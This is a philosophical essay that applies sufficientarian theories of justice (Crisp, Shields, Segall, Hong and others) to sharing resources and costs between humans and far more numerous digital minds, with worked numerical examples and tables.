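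Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, doubts that any value justifies a sufficiency threshold. He sets the welfare threshold at 20 and compares two people at 19 and 25 with the same two at 21 and 22. Sufficientarians prefer the second outcome although the total is lower, so they cannot be trying to produce the most welfare. They might say that they want to end poverty or exploitation, but Segall thinks those goals matter because of something more basic, such as equality or welfare, which does not stop mattering at 20.

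For humans, satiable values are useful mainly for defending the floor. They explain why a need for food, shelter or safety is urgent and a digital mind's wish for a tenth galaxy is not. But they give a human whose needs are already met no claim to a share of the galaxies.

### One society or two

The egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin objected to giving more wine to either the Rich or the Super-rich in the Beverly Hills example while millions of children die of preventable causes. Crisp (2003) replies in *Egalitarianism and Compassion* that the example contains no such children. On his account, the Rich and the Super-rich are the only people in their world, and we should imagine ourselves as a god who can rain cases of wine on one group or the other.

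Cholewa (2024), in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, thinks the answer depends on how the two groups are related. He first puts them in our own world, where some readers will share Temkin's wish to give the wine to nobody. Then he puts all 10,010 people in a single society with no one else in it. The Rich, about one person in a thousand, are worse off than everyone else there through no fault of their own. He thinks this gives them some priority, though the much larger number of Super-rich may outweigh it. Finally, he puts the groups in separate worlds, where he sees no reason to favour the Rich and thinks the wine should go where it does the most good.

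These are one philosopher's intuitions, and Crisp has the opposite intuition about the shared society. But Casal similarly says it seems odd to worry about whether people in another galaxy are better off than we are. Cholewa proposes two thresholds, a fixed one like Crisp's and a second that takes account of how others are doing.

If Cholewa is right, it matters a great deal whether humans and digital minds share a society. At first they probably would, since they would use the same power grids and courts and pay taxes to the same governments. If most digital minds later lived around other stars, where radio messages would take years to arrive, the two groups would be more like Cholewa's separate worlds. Humans' claims based on fairness would then be strongest early on, before most of the surplus existed.

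### Humans as the Rich

Suppose that the Rich are 8 billion humans at level 80 and the Super-rich are 8 trillion digital minds at level 90, the same ratio as in Crisp's example. If the benefits are the same size and only the total counts, the wine should go to the digital minds. Crisp's spectator feels no compassion for anyone who is doing well, whether human or digital, and I doubt that many people who agreed with Crisp would change their minds just because the Super-rich run on computers.

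But digital minds may have far more than a ten-point lead. Crisp's scale stops at 101, so a person at 80 already has most of what any life can offer. On the bounded welfare curve in the previous section, a human with the 10-kilowatt floor would have only about 9% of the maximum, and would need 400 kilowatts to reach 80%. Humans at the floor may have enough by present standards, but they would be much further from the maximum than the Rich in Crisp's Beverly Hills case.

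Crisp considers a similar case, asking whether the spectator would raise the threshold on learning that the universe contains trillions of beings whose lives are much better than the best on Earth. He finds the question hard, but his intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life is enough "for any being".

Eighty good years may seem plenty because nobody now gets much more. If digital minds lived for thousands of subjective years, a treatment might give humans the same using a trivial share of the surplus. On Crisp's view, refusing that treatment to an 80-year-old would be something like refusing a rich person a case of Latour. I think many people who were unconcerned about the wine would be troubled by that. Part of the reason the gap between the Rich and the Super-rich in Beverly Hills looks trivial seems to be that their prospects are much the same.

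The wine also comes more than once, and it is harder to be indifferent to the hundredth shipment than to the first. If a shipment arrives every year and always goes to the larger group, after a century the digital minds are at 290 and the humans are still at 80.

#### Different kinds of being

Crisp's theory does not require the two groups to be alike, although the intuition behind it does. He accepts that the theory may have strange results for animals. In one of his cases, the threshold is 5, a thousand humans in considerable pain are at 6, and a contented dog is at 3. We can raise the humans to 20 by relieving their pain or raise the dog to 4 with better biscuits. The theory gives priority to the dog, and Crisp says he is prepared to take that view seriously. By the same reasoning, a contented but very simple digital mind below the threshold could have priority over every human above it.

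He mentions an alternative from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, which compares how an individual is doing with, among other things, the lives its own capacities make possible. By this standard, the dog is doing fine. But the standard could be worse for humans. A super-beneficiary at 1,000 that could reach 10,000 might count as badly off, while a human at 80 out of a possible 101 would count as fortunate.

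Feelings about one's own group could also distort these judgements. Crisp suspects that our sense of unfairness began as envy, so he would presumably be suspicious of humans who resented their richer neighbours. *Why not More Equality?* replies that a judgement can be correct even if it came from envy, and adds that well-off people may call sufficiency enough because they gain from the inequality that remains. Since humans would have a motive to find the gap unjust and digital minds would have one to find it harmless, pointing to motives doesn't show which judgement is correct.

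#### Invented numbers

Some sufficientarians distrust numerical counterexamples to their view. In 2023 one of them argued that these examples persuade us with numbers that have no meaningful content in terms of the view being tested, and called this the "numbers fallacy". When a critic puts one person at 99 and another at 200, with the threshold at 100, we assume that being one unit short must be trivial. But if 100 is the point where a person stops lacking something important, the person at 99 still lacks it.

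This is a fair complaint about many of the cases in this debate, including some used by sufficientarians, such as Beverly Hills, which also relies on numbers. It doesn't apply to Casal's hospital, where the patients miss out on visitors' rooms and good food rather than on units.

Figures for energy have a clear meaning, but nobody can say what a life at a welfare level of 290 would be like, or how we would find out that a digital mind was living one. The argument for giving the surplus to super-beneficiaries depends on such welfare figures. Doubting them helps humans a little by weakening a rival's claim, but it does not give humans a claim of their own.

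#### A higher threshold

Another answer to Casal is to raise the threshold until the inequality above it no longer seems to matter. Robert Huseby sets his upper threshold at contentment with one's life, well above basic needs. *Why not More Equality?* agrees that indifference to inequality above the threshold is much easier to accept when the threshold is high.

A floor set at contentment could be a large gain for humans, because it might have to include long life, meaningful work and a good deal of leisure. It would still guarantee them nothing above that level. Contentment is also an awkward standard when engineers can design minds. A digital mind that could never be content would always be below the threshold, and if benefits below the threshold had lexical priority, that mind could claim everything contented humans had above theirs. Frankfurt's version avoids this by setting the threshold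 where it would be reasonable to be content, but somebody would have to decide what is reasonable for a mind unlike any we know.

### What the negative thesis permits

"No priority above the threshold" can mean at least three things, and they have very different consequences for humans.

It may mean that anything goes. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, state the core of the doctrine formally. Let *n*(*a*, α) be the number of people in outcome *a* whose well-being is at least α, the threshold. Then

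*a* is at least as good as *b* if and only if *n*(*a*, α) ≥ *n*(*b*, α).

If everybody has enough in both outcomes, the two counts are equal and the outcomes tie. Giving the whole surplus to digital minds therefore ties with sharing it equally and with destroying it. The paper states that it is describing sufficientarianism, not defending it, and that anyone who can't accept its properties should reject it.

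Or it may mean that the larger total is better. Crisp says of the Beverly Hills case that "only utilities matter", and he also calls utilitarianism above the threshold a plausible view, though he notes that his argument from compassion does not imply it. Yitzhak Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a similar position, weak sufficientarianism. On this view, priority for the worse off fades to zero as people approach the threshold, but at every level it matters more to benefit more people and to give them larger benefits.

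The remaining possibility is that justice gives no reason to favor the worse off above the floor, but other values do. Temkin imagines that his daughters Andrea and Becky both have excellent lives, but Andrea finds a $20 bill on her walk every week and Becky never does. When he sees a bill on the path, he arranges for Becky to find it. Temkin thinks fairness is a reason to do this. Crisp thinks Becky has no claim of justice, but he would still let her have the money, because that would be kinder and because she would be more excited by a first windfall than Andrea would be by another.

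Crisp's reasons depend on Becky enjoying the money more. If Andrea were a super-beneficiary, those reasons would favour giving her the bill, and every later bill too. Fairness as Temkin understands it would still favour Becky, because she has done worse than her sister through no fault of her own, but Crisp does not accept that as a reason. Humans who rely on values other than justice would need values that do not depend only on enjoyment, such as gratitude to the people who built the first digital minds, or respect for promises.

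The table assumes that everyone has enough, that nobody yet owns the surplus, and that digital minds gain more from each unit than humans do.

| | Anything goes | The larger total is better | Justice is silent, other values apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds get the whole surplus | Permitted | Required | Not unjust, but perhaps ungrateful |
| Humans get a tenth of it | Permitted | Wrong | Not a duty of justice, but perhaps generous |
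| Someone destroys it | Permitted | Wrong | Not unjust, but wasteful |

Above the floor, maximising total well-being is worse for humans than having no rule at all. Without a rule, humans may end up with nothing above the floor, but they may also do well, through luck or bargaining, or because digital minds like them, and nobody will have acted wrongly. Maximising makes all those better outcomes wrong. Suppose humans have ten units of resources more than they need, and digital minds get 120 times as much well-being from each unit. Those resources would produce 10 units of well-being if humans kept them and 1,200 if digital minds had them, so the transfer is required, leaving humans exactly at the threshold. Lexical priority for the needy could also keep humans there, but maximising does so even when no digital mind is in need.

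Casal also notes that if there could be more than a billion future people for each of us, principles that add up benefits let them easily "outvote" us and demand enormous sacrifices. A floor would limit the sacrifice, but future people would still outnumber us.

Shields's agnosticism is more useful to humans than any of these, because it leaves room for a further principle. How much of the surplus humans get then depends on which principle is added. In the world of 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds, equal shares per head would give humans about 0.1% of the surplus. That is ten times their share under Shulman and Bostrom's Policy C, though it would shrink as digital minds made copies. Equal well-being could give humans most of the surplus for a long time, because their well-being would start so far behind. Utilitarianism would give them none of it.

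*Why not More Equality?* notes that some people may leave open the question of justice above the threshold because they expect that getting everyone enough will take centuries. It calls this a mistake, since many services in affluent societies already raise that question. Very rapid growth would make the mistake more serious.

### The rule that groups choose

When researchers asked ordinary people to choose a rule for distributing income, something close to maximising the total above a floor was the clear favourite.

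In the 1980s Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer set out to test a famous idea of John Rawls, who argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. They put students into groups of five and taught them four rules:

- make the lowest income as high as possible;
- make the average income as high as possible;
- make the average as high as possible while keeping everyone above a floor;
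- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest.

Each group discussed the rules and tried to agree unanimously on one. Groups that chose a floor also had to set its level. The experimenters then assigned each student to an income class at random and paid them according to the rule, so a bad choice could cost them real money.

More than three-quarters of the groups chose the highest average with a floor. Hardly any chose Rawls's rule, and few wanted to limit the gap between rich and poor. When researchers in Poland repeated the experiment, the highest average with a floor was again the favourite.

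The result supports a guaranteed floor, because people who might have landed at the bottom insisted on one. But with digital minds in the population, the rest of the rule works against humans, who would earn only about one in a thousand of the 8.008 trillion incomes that make up the average. If everyone started with the same income, doubling every human's income would raise the average by 0.1%, and so would raising every digital mind's income by 0.1%.

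How we divide a fixed sum of money makes no difference under the rule, because the average stays the same. The rule favours digital minds when they would produce more with the same resources, because investing in them then makes the average grow faster. If we replace income with well-being, the rule favours them even when resources are fixed, because super-beneficiaries get more well-being from each unit. In both cases, the surplus above the human floor goes to digital minds.

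It would be a stretch to say the students endorsed this. They were dividing modest sums among five people who were alike in almost every relevant way. When they chose a floor with a high average, each of them might still have ended up in any income class, including the highest, whereas humans living among digital minds would already know which group they belonged to.

Reasoning from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would not help them much. Someone who did not know whether they would be a human or a digital mind would have about one chance in a thousand of being human. If they cared only about their own expected income, they would give up almost 1,000 units of income above the floor in a human life for one extra unit in a digital life.

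## A cost shared by two groups that both have enough: how claims change at the threshold

In "The Prospects for Sufficientarianism" (2012), Liam Shields considers a cost that must fall on one of two groups. Both have enough, but one is much better off. Most people would place the cost on the better-off group, but a pure sufficientarian has no reason of justice to prefer that to the regressive alternative. In his book *Just Enough* (2016), Shields supposes that everyone who pays the top rate of income tax still has enough afterwards. If so, the negative thesis gives us no reason to raise the next billion from billionaires rather than from surgeons.

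Humans living among far richer digital minds would often face this kind of choice. Somebody has to pay for courts, power lines and defence, and a floor only limits how poor humans can become by paying for them.

### Who pays the bill

Suppose the threshold is 100 units of welfare. Ten humans are at 110 each, and 1,000 digital minds are at 1,000 each. One group must give up 100 units of resources, split equally among its members. Assume for now that a unit of resources is worth one unit of welfare to anyone. If the humans give up the resources, each drops to 100, and if the digital minds do, each drops to 999.9. Everyone has enough either way, so pure sufficientarianism is neutral.

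A pure sufficientarian has one reason to take sides, which is the risk of falling below the threshold. A human at exactly 100 has nothing in reserve, so any loss would push him below it, while a digital mind at 999.9 could absorb almost any loss. Kanschik argues along these lines in "Why sufficientarianism is not indifferent to progressive taxation" (2015): people who are better off run a smaller risk of falling below the threshold, so taxing them more heavily protects sufficiency. That would let the ten humans keep a cushion. But a reliable floor, under which the state promptly restores anyone who falls below 100, would remove most of the risk and so most of the reason for the cushion.

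A prioritarian favors the worse-off group without appealing to risk. One simple prioritarian rule is to take the square root of each individual's welfare, add up the results and choose the outcome with the larger sum. Square roots grow more slowly as welfare rises, so a loss at 110 counts for more than an equal loss at 1,000. The table shows how much each sum falls when one group or the other bears the loss. Logarithms give even more priority to the worse off, while simply adding up welfare gives them none.

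| Rule | Humans pay | Digital minds pay, equal efficiency | Digital minds pay, five times the efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Square roots | 4.88 | 1.58 | 7.91 |
| Logarithms | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Each rule places the burden on whichever group's loss lowers the sum less. When both groups turn resources into welfare equally well, the total rule gives a tie, and the square-root rule places the burden on the digital minds by a wide margin. In the last column, digital minds get five units of welfare from each unit of resources, so bearing the burden lowers each one's welfare by 0.5 units instead of 0.1. Both rules then place the burden on the humans. Each human gives up everything they have above the threshold to spare each digital mind from losing one two-thousandth of its welfare.

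The square-root rule switches sides at the efficiency *e* where the two losses are equal:

1,000 × (√1,000 − √(1,000 − 0.1*e*)) = 10 × (√110 − √100)

This gives an *e* of about 3.1. With logarithms, the switch comes at about 9.5. A shortcut for small bills is that the square-root rule charges the digital minds only if their efficiency is less than the square root of the ratio between the two welfare levels, here √(1,000/110), or about 3. At the efficiency ratio of 120 to one that Shulman and Bostrom use for illustration, each digital mind would need a welfare level of about 1.5 million before the rule charged them instead of the humans.

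### Shields's shift thesis

The threshold played no part in those prioritarian calculations. Taking square roots gives almost the same result for a human at 101 as for one at 99, and the cost would have fallen on the same group if the threshold had been 50.

On Shields's shift thesis, the threshold matters, but people above it can still have claims. *Reply to Critics* (Shields 2017) restates the thesis in terms of marginal weight, which is how strong our reason is to give somebody one more unit. This weight falls as the person becomes better off, and at the threshold it starts to fall at a different rate.

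For example, suppose a unit of welfare counts for 10 when it goes to someone at zero. Its weight falls steadily to 1 at the threshold, then much more slowly, to 0.55 at a welfare level of 1,000. A human at 110 then has a claim of 0.995 per unit, and a digital mind at 1,000 has a claim of 0.55, so the loss falls on the digital minds as long as their efficiency is below about 1.8.

On this view, people above the threshold still have claims of justice, which answers the indifference objection. But the thesis alone doesn't settle which group should bear the loss, so we need a second principle for the surplus. The weight could fall to 1 at the threshold and stay there, in which case total welfare determines the outcome and the humans bear the loss if digital minds are even slightly more efficient. Or equality could determine the outcome instead.

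Shields accepts this. Replying to *Why not More Equality?*, which describes him as an agnostic, he argues that a definition of sufficientarianism should leave room for many views, and that above the threshold it rules out only the rule that already applies below it. He thinks some principle does apply above the threshold, and mentions that he believes equality matters, but he doesn't choose a principle.

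Timmer shows how one reason can support both a floor and a different rule for distributing resources above it. If justice requires equal opportunity, people below the threshold need enough resources to pursue any opportunities at all. Above the threshold, gaps in resources must stay small enough that the richest do not have far better chances than everyone else. Someone who defends the human floor this way also has an argument about how to distribute the surplus.

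#### Where a shift could come from

Claims can change at the threshold because a value is satiable, meaning that it stops giving us reasons once we have satisfied it. Shields's example is autonomy. He thinks people need a certain amount of it to hold their beliefs freely. Once they have that amount, more autonomy might make them happier, but freedom no longer gives us a reason to provide it.

A shift can also occur where one reason overtakes another. Shields imagines a reason that weakens as a person gets more of some good, alongside one that always has a weight of 5. If the weakening reason has a weight of 500 divided by the person's welfare, it is the stronger of the two until welfare reaches 100, and the constant reason is stronger after that. This would be bad for the ten humans, because the constant reason gives a human at 110 and a digital mind at 1,000 equally strong claims to a unit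 of welfare, so any advantage in efficiency is enough to make the humans bear the loss.

Shields uses a similar clash of interests to explain when a parent is good enough to keep a child whom someone else could raise better. A parent may fall short of the best available custodian, as long as the shortfall doesn't outweigh the parent's own interest in raising the child. Humans who hold resources that digital minds could put to better use are in a loosely comparable position, and it is encouraging that the current holder doesn't have to be the best one. But an interest strong enough to outweigh a small shortfall may not outweigh one of 120 to one.

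### Equality, ceilings and extra thresholds

An egalitarian who wants the smallest possible gap would make the digital minds pay, however efficient they are. If the humans pay, the gap between the groups grows from 890 to 900. If the digital minds pay, it shrinks, and it shrinks more the more efficient they are, because they lose more welfare. At an efficiency of 1,000, they would lose 100,000 units of welfare in total to save the humans 100. Someone who cared only about equality would want to destroy some of the digital minds' welfare even when there was no cost to cover. This is the levelling-down objection, which Shields mentions as one reason to combine several principles rather than rely on one.

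Another possibility is to add an upper threshold. Huseby puts his at contentment and gives people below it absolute priority over people above it. How much this protects the humans depends on where contentment falls. If it is at 150, the humans are below it and the digital minds are above it, so the digital minds bear the cost unless that would push them below 150 too, which happens when their efficiency is above 8,500. If it is at 2,000, both groups are between the thresholds, so the upper threshold hardly protects the humans and we need another rule to choose between the groups.

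In *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, Hickey (2023) recommends combining a floor with a ceiling. The ceiling comes from limitarianism, Ingrid Robeyns's view that people can have too much. People below the floor are entitled to more. People between the floor and the ceiling may keep what they have, although they can't demand it as a right, and people above the ceiling have a duty to give up the excess. For example, the gap between incomes of $60,000 and $65,000 may not matter, while the gap between $15,000 and $1 million does. With a ceiling at a welfare level of 500, the digital minds would have to bear the cost.

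But limitarians usually put the ceiling on resources, which could be disastrous for humans. In the earlier example, a digital mind lives well on 21 watts while each human gets 10 kilowatts, nearly 500 times as much. A limit on energy per head would affect the humans long before it affected any digital mind.

A ceiling can also be too high to protect anyone's share above the floor. Hickey suggests that scarcity alone commits sufficientarians to some limit on what one person may have, and gives the example of ten people who share 30 units and are each entitled to two. Nobody may have more than 12, because the other nine need 18. But that limit still allows one person to take the entire surplus.

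Hickey also gives a reason to prefer the bill to Crisp's Beverly Hills case. Following David Hume and John Rawls, he holds that principles of distributive justice apply only where resources are moderately scarce. If the only question left is which comfortable people get more fine wine, resources may not be scarce enough for those principles to apply, and he suspects this is why we don't care who gets the wine. The bill, by contrast, is a cost somebody has to bear. Hickey also doubts that growth would end scarcity, because people's wants would grow too.

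### Hong's group prioritarianism

In *Group prioritarianism* (2024), Frank Hong designs a rule for a world of humans and super-beneficiaries, and tries to show that AI should not replace humanity even if welfare is the only thing that matters.

Most theories of this kind, however, favour replacing humans with digital minds. Hong supposes that the resources one happy human needs could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's well-being. Exchanging the human for the ten raises total well-being, average well-being and the prioritarian sum. If each such exchange makes the world better, the best world has no humans in it. Replacing one human at 110 with ten digital minds at 1,000 removes 10.5 from the sum of square roots and adds 316. So the rule that spared the humans the loss when both groups were equally efficient would also approve of replacing them.

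Hong's solution gives priority to groups. He adds up the welfare of all humans and, separately, of all digital minds, applies a function such as the square root to each total, and adds the results. In the example, the totals are 1,100 for humans and 1,000,000 for digital minds. The bill lowers Hong's sum by 1.54 if the humans pay and by 0.05 if the digital minds pay. Under this rule, the digital minds pay unless they are more than about 31 times as efficient as the humans. When the square root applies to individuals, that threshold is about three times.

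If there were 100,000 digital minds instead of 1,000, that figure would rise to about 309. Under Hong's rule, every copy makes the digital minds' group better off and so strengthens the human claim. With an equal basic income, by contrast, each copy reduces everybody's share.

#### How much humans would get

Hong also applies the rule to the division of all resources. If digital minds are *e* times as efficient as humans, and *x* and *y* are the human and digital shares, the best division maximises

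√*x* + √(*ey*)

where *x* and *y* add up to everything there is. At the maximum, *y* is *e* times *x*. If digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient, humans get about 0.1 percent. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get 0.01 percent, which is the share Shulman and Bostrom proposed in Policy C.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the square root is only one possible function. At an efficiency of 10,000, humans get about one ten-thousandth of the universe with square roots, but about 4.4 percent with fourth roots. With logarithms, they get half at any efficiency. The result depends heavily on the function, but Hong calls group prioritarianism a family of views and doesn't argue for a particular one.

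#### Which groups count

The human share also depends on what counts as a group. The rule becomes ordinary utilitarianism if everyone is one group and ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a group. Hong suggests counting a feature when it helps to explain very large differences in well-being, as being a super-beneficiary obviously does. He doesn't strictly require this, since Cantonese speakers in China may deserve their own schools and news channels even if they are no worse off than other people. By the same reasoning, humans surrounded by AI systems with only human-level well-being would still count as a minority, and he says they might need human schools and planets suited to humans.

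Hong doesn't say how many groups the digital minds would form. If they came in 999 kinds and each kind counted as a group, then with logarithms humans would get 0.1 percent of resources instead of half. He considers a related worry, that somebody might put each new digital mind in its own group, and replies that this isn't in our power because we would have to treat each one completely differently. But companies could easily build many kinds of mind with different needs and abilities, and a separate group for each kind would not be far-fetched.

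To block some abuses, Hong adds the principle that we cannot compare worlds that contain different groups. Without it, a government could improve the world by oppressing bald people slightly, which would make them a separate group. If each group's score is the square root of its units, a single group with 1,000 units scores 31.6, while two groups with almost 500 each score nearly 44.7 together. The principle also means that creating a group of digital minds doesn't make the world better. Once they exist, though, replacing humanity with them would make it worse. Hong accepts the unpleasant consequence that, in his theory, creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either.

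Past welfare counts too. Hong defends this because it helps explain why a formerly oppressed group could still be owed reparations after its members have caught up. But counting past welfare could work against humans at first, because humanity would start with the accumulated well-being of everyone who has ever lived, so the first digital minds would belong to the worse-off group.

The rule can also be harsh to individuals. Hong describes a vast population whose lives are barely worth living and a handful of extremely well-off royals. If the function gives enough priority to the smaller total, creating one more royal with a merely okay life can be better than doubling the welfare of everyone in the vast population. Digital minds could be treated the same way. A million of them at a welfare level of 10 would have a total of 10 million, and Hong's rule would make them bear the cost, although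 each is far below the threshold of 100 and every human is above it. To avoid such results, Hong suggests a different way of adding up a group's welfare. A floor for every individual, human or digital, would also prevent them, which is a good reason to keep one even if Hong is right about groups.

### Why anything should change at the threshold

The shift objection is most convincing against lexical priority. In the bill example, if one more unit would push the humans below 100, they go from paying the whole bill to paying nothing, however much worse off that leaves the digital minds. Arneson objected that a tiny difference in the facts shouldn't matter so much.

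Shields's thesis doesn't require such a jump. In the version worked out above, a unit of welfare has a weight of 1.09 at a level of 99 and just under 1 at a level of 101, so the weight changes little at the threshold. But an efficient enough digital mind can then have a stronger claim than a human on either side of the threshold. A floor that protected humans no matter how efficient digital minds were would face Arneson's objection.

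#### Nielsen's defence of indifference

Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, thinks giving up the negative thesis was a mistake. He doubts that a bend in a single curve describes what Shields has in mind. He would draw two lines, one for our strong reason to bring people up to the threshold and one for the weaker reasons, such as fairness, that take over once they reach it. Shields would then have to explain how the two are related.

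If the weaker reasons can sometimes outweigh the stronger ones, we might have to help a responsible person who already has enough before an irresponsible person who does not. Nielsen thinks that makes sufficiency just one consideration among many. If the weaker reasons never can, he can't see how Shields differs from egalitarians who also care about absolute need. With the threshold at 5, Shields would then also have to prefer a world with all six people at 5 to a world with five people at 1,000 and one at 3, which he finds implausible.

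Shields replies that he finds lexical priority implausible because it would let even a tiny disadvantage outweigh any benefit to other people, however large. He prefers a broad definition of sufficientarianism to one that covers only views with well-known problems. This is a reasonable defense of the doctrine, but those problems come from the same lexical priority that makes a floor so attractive to a vulnerable minority.

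Nielsen is also one of the sufficientarians who distrust numerical counterexamples. If level 5 stands for a stable income, good housing, good health and good schools for one's children, he doesn't see what it would mean to be 200 times better off than that. He concludes that we can't compare a benefit above the threshold with a benefit below it, just as four loaves of bread have a different value to a hungry person than to someone with a full larder.

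Shields replies that if numbers cannot represent how well off people are, it isn't clear how anyone can be better or worse off at all, and that it is odd for numbers to matter below the threshold but not above it. He adds that denying that huge inequalities are possible doesn't defend the claim that they wouldn't matter, and compares this to defending utilitarianism by denying that slavery would maximise utility. This last reply is especially strong for digital minds, because we can describe the inequality without welfare scores. For example, one group might live for thousands of subjective years and the other for about eighty.

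#### Segall's search for a grounding value

Segall, who argued that sufficientarians can't be aiming at the largest total, looks for other values that might make the threshold matter. He considers compassion, but sufficientarians think the outcome is better when a poor man strikes gold and rises above the threshold, even though nobody showed any compassion.

The size of the benefit can't be why sufficientarians give priority to helping someone cross the threshold. Segall borrows an example in which a spoonful of caviar gives a hungry homeless person exactly as much pleasure as it gives a wealthy connoisseur. Sufficientarians would still give it to the homeless person.

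In another case, Bob's guardian must choose a health plan for him, where a welfare level of 20 counts as enough. One plan guarantees Bob a level of 21. The other gives him an even chance of 19 or 30, for an average of 24.5. Segall thinks the gamble is plausibly in Bob's best interests, but a sufficientarian who gives lexical priority to benefits below the threshold must choose the guarantee. Someone negotiating for humanity on the same principle would have to turn down an even chance of a large share of the surplus if losing would leave humanity slightly below the floor.

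Segall concludes that the threshold must rest on a value that doesn't depend on anyone being better off, and he can't find one. He quickly rejects virtue and desert. Priority for the worse off doesn't pick out a particular threshold, and an appeal to fairness doesn't explain why fairness would change at the threshold. He sees no value in autonomy apart from the good it does people.

Segall acknowledges that the argument applies only to sufficientarians who say that some outcomes are better than others, not to those who say that we owe people enough. A floor for humans could be something we owe them. Shields writes about our reasons to benefit people. His 2017 reply wasn't addressed to Segall, but it suggests what he might say about autonomy. He writes that freedom matters as well as flourishing, and that freedom requires a certain amount of autonomy, which nothing else can replace.

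Timmer's reply to a different complaint, that thresholds are arbitrary, also helps a little. He thinks we can sometimes say where a threshold belongs, as with the food a person needs to be well nourished. Often we don't need to be exact. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, nobody needed a precise definition of basic needs to see that many people couldn't meet theirs. If we have good reasons to distinguish people who lack necessities from people who don't, we have good reasons to use a threshold.

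These replies make a floor easier to defend. But nourishment and the freedom to hold one's own beliefs are satiable, so any claim a human at 110 has against a digital mind at 1,000 must come from the second principle.

### If the bill comes every year

Suppose the same cost recurs every year and nothing else changes anyone's welfare. If digital minds are five times as efficient as humans, then under the square-root rule alone the humans bear the cost for seven years, until each of them is at 40. With lexical priority for people below 100, the humans bear it only once, as long as the digital minds can bear it without falling below 100.

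If the digital minds are only twice as efficient, the rule makes them bear the cost instead, for about 2,900 years before the humans bear any of it. So a human above the threshold does have a claim. But its strength depends on how efficient the digital minds are, and engineers can keep improving that. If an upgrade made the digital minds five times as efficient, the humans would have to bear the next cost, even though nothing in their own lives had changed.

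## A protected human minority: relative status

Even if the digital minds agreed to cover every shared cost and each human kept a comfortable floor for life, humans would still be a small minority among richer and faster minds, which could outbid them, look down on them and outvote them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that most people already accept protecting minorities with expensive needs, such as "the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos, and the British Royal ...".

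These four groups live on very different terms.

| Minority | Protection | Rank | Vote | Say over its own terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | Pensions, healthcare | Often high | Yes | A lot |
| Disabled people | Benefits, laws against discrimination | Still often low | Usually | Some, after decades of campaigning |
| White rhinos | Guards, limits on the horn trade | None | No | None |
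| British Royal Family | Police guards, public money | The highest | By convention, the monarch doesn't | Influence, but no final say |
| Humans on a floor | A guaranteed income | Unsettled | Perhaps, as a tiny minority | None, unless the law provides it |

Elderly people are the most reassuring precedent. They vote, many of them own property, and young voters who cut pensions are cutting income they hope to receive themselves. Digital minds will not become human with age, so they would lack that self-interested reason to protect the floor. Some humans might become digital minds, though. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a person could survive as an emulation, a detailed computer model of their brain. Former humans might well vote for the floor their human relatives live on.

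There are fewer disabled people than old people, and in some countries people under guardianship still lose the right to vote. Disabled people won much of what they have by insisting that they were owed it as citizens.

The rhinos' keepers protect them, but also decide where they live, which of them breed, and whether to saw off their horns to deter poachers. Conservationists mostly want the species to survive, which takes far fewer rhinos than the land could support. If digital minds valued humans in the same way, they might consider a few thousand of us in a well-run reserve enough.

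The British Royal Family has high rank, though its official grant for 2025–26 was £132 million, about 0.01% of public spending and the same share that policy C gives humans. But Parliament controls the money, and rank lasts only while other people honor it. The Romanovs ranked as high as anyone until they lost the Russian throne in 1917.

A group can be safe but powerless, and high status doesn't guarantee safety. A human minority with a guaranteed floor could still lose its position in competition for scarce goods, its equal standing with other citizens, and its control over the floor itself.

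### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that growth cannot give everybody certain goods, because their value depends on how many other people have them. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift refined the idea in "Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods" (2006), defining a good as positional if your place in its distribution affects how much your share is worth to you. Education is the usual example. A degree that once got you a job may not get you one when every other applicant has a better degree, even though you know as much as before.

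Having less than digital minds can harm humans even if nobody feels envy. Suppose the floor entitles every human to a lawyer as good as any working today. If the other side's lawyer thinks a thousand times faster, the human may lose anyway. Humans could also be outbid for a house by the sea, and raising the floor would not help much if digital minds raised their bids by more.

For goods like these, taking something from those ahead can make those behind better off in absolute terms, so the levelling-down objection is much weaker here than for welfare. A court that gave both sides equally good lawyers would make the human better off, even if it spent nothing extra on him.

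### Surveys about getting ahead

People also care about rank for its own sake, and researchers have tried to measure how much. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey that asked people to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, you earn $50,000 and others earn $25,000, and in the second, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. Anyone who cares only about what the money buys should choose the second world.

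Between a third and a half of respondents, depending on the incomes, have chosen to earn less in order to be ahead of others. In one run, 33% gave up half their income to be ahead, and 48% did when all the incomes were four times as high. This casts doubt on the expectation that a generous floor would make humans stop caring about rank.

Later surveys have used the same design. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) surveyed 1,552 people in Germany, who could also answer that they had no preference. The income question was a choice between €3,000 a month where others get €2,000 and €4,000 a month where others get €6,000.

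| Good | Chose to be ahead of others | Chose to have more in absolute terms |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 32.8% | More than 32.8% |
| Leisure | 25.3% | 50.5% |
| Debt (less of it) | 16.4% | 45.9% |

A child's intelligence was the only item for which more people chose to be ahead than to have more. People who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose being ahead for every item except debt, although the link for leisure disappeared after controlling for other attitudes. This suggests that the choice between being ahead and having more does measure concern about rank.

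*Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes similar patterns from Solnick and Hemenway's work. In 1998, they found that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time was the least. In their 2005 survey, health and safety were near the bottom. A floor is well suited to providing health, safety and free time, but it can't make anyone's child more intelligent than other people's children.

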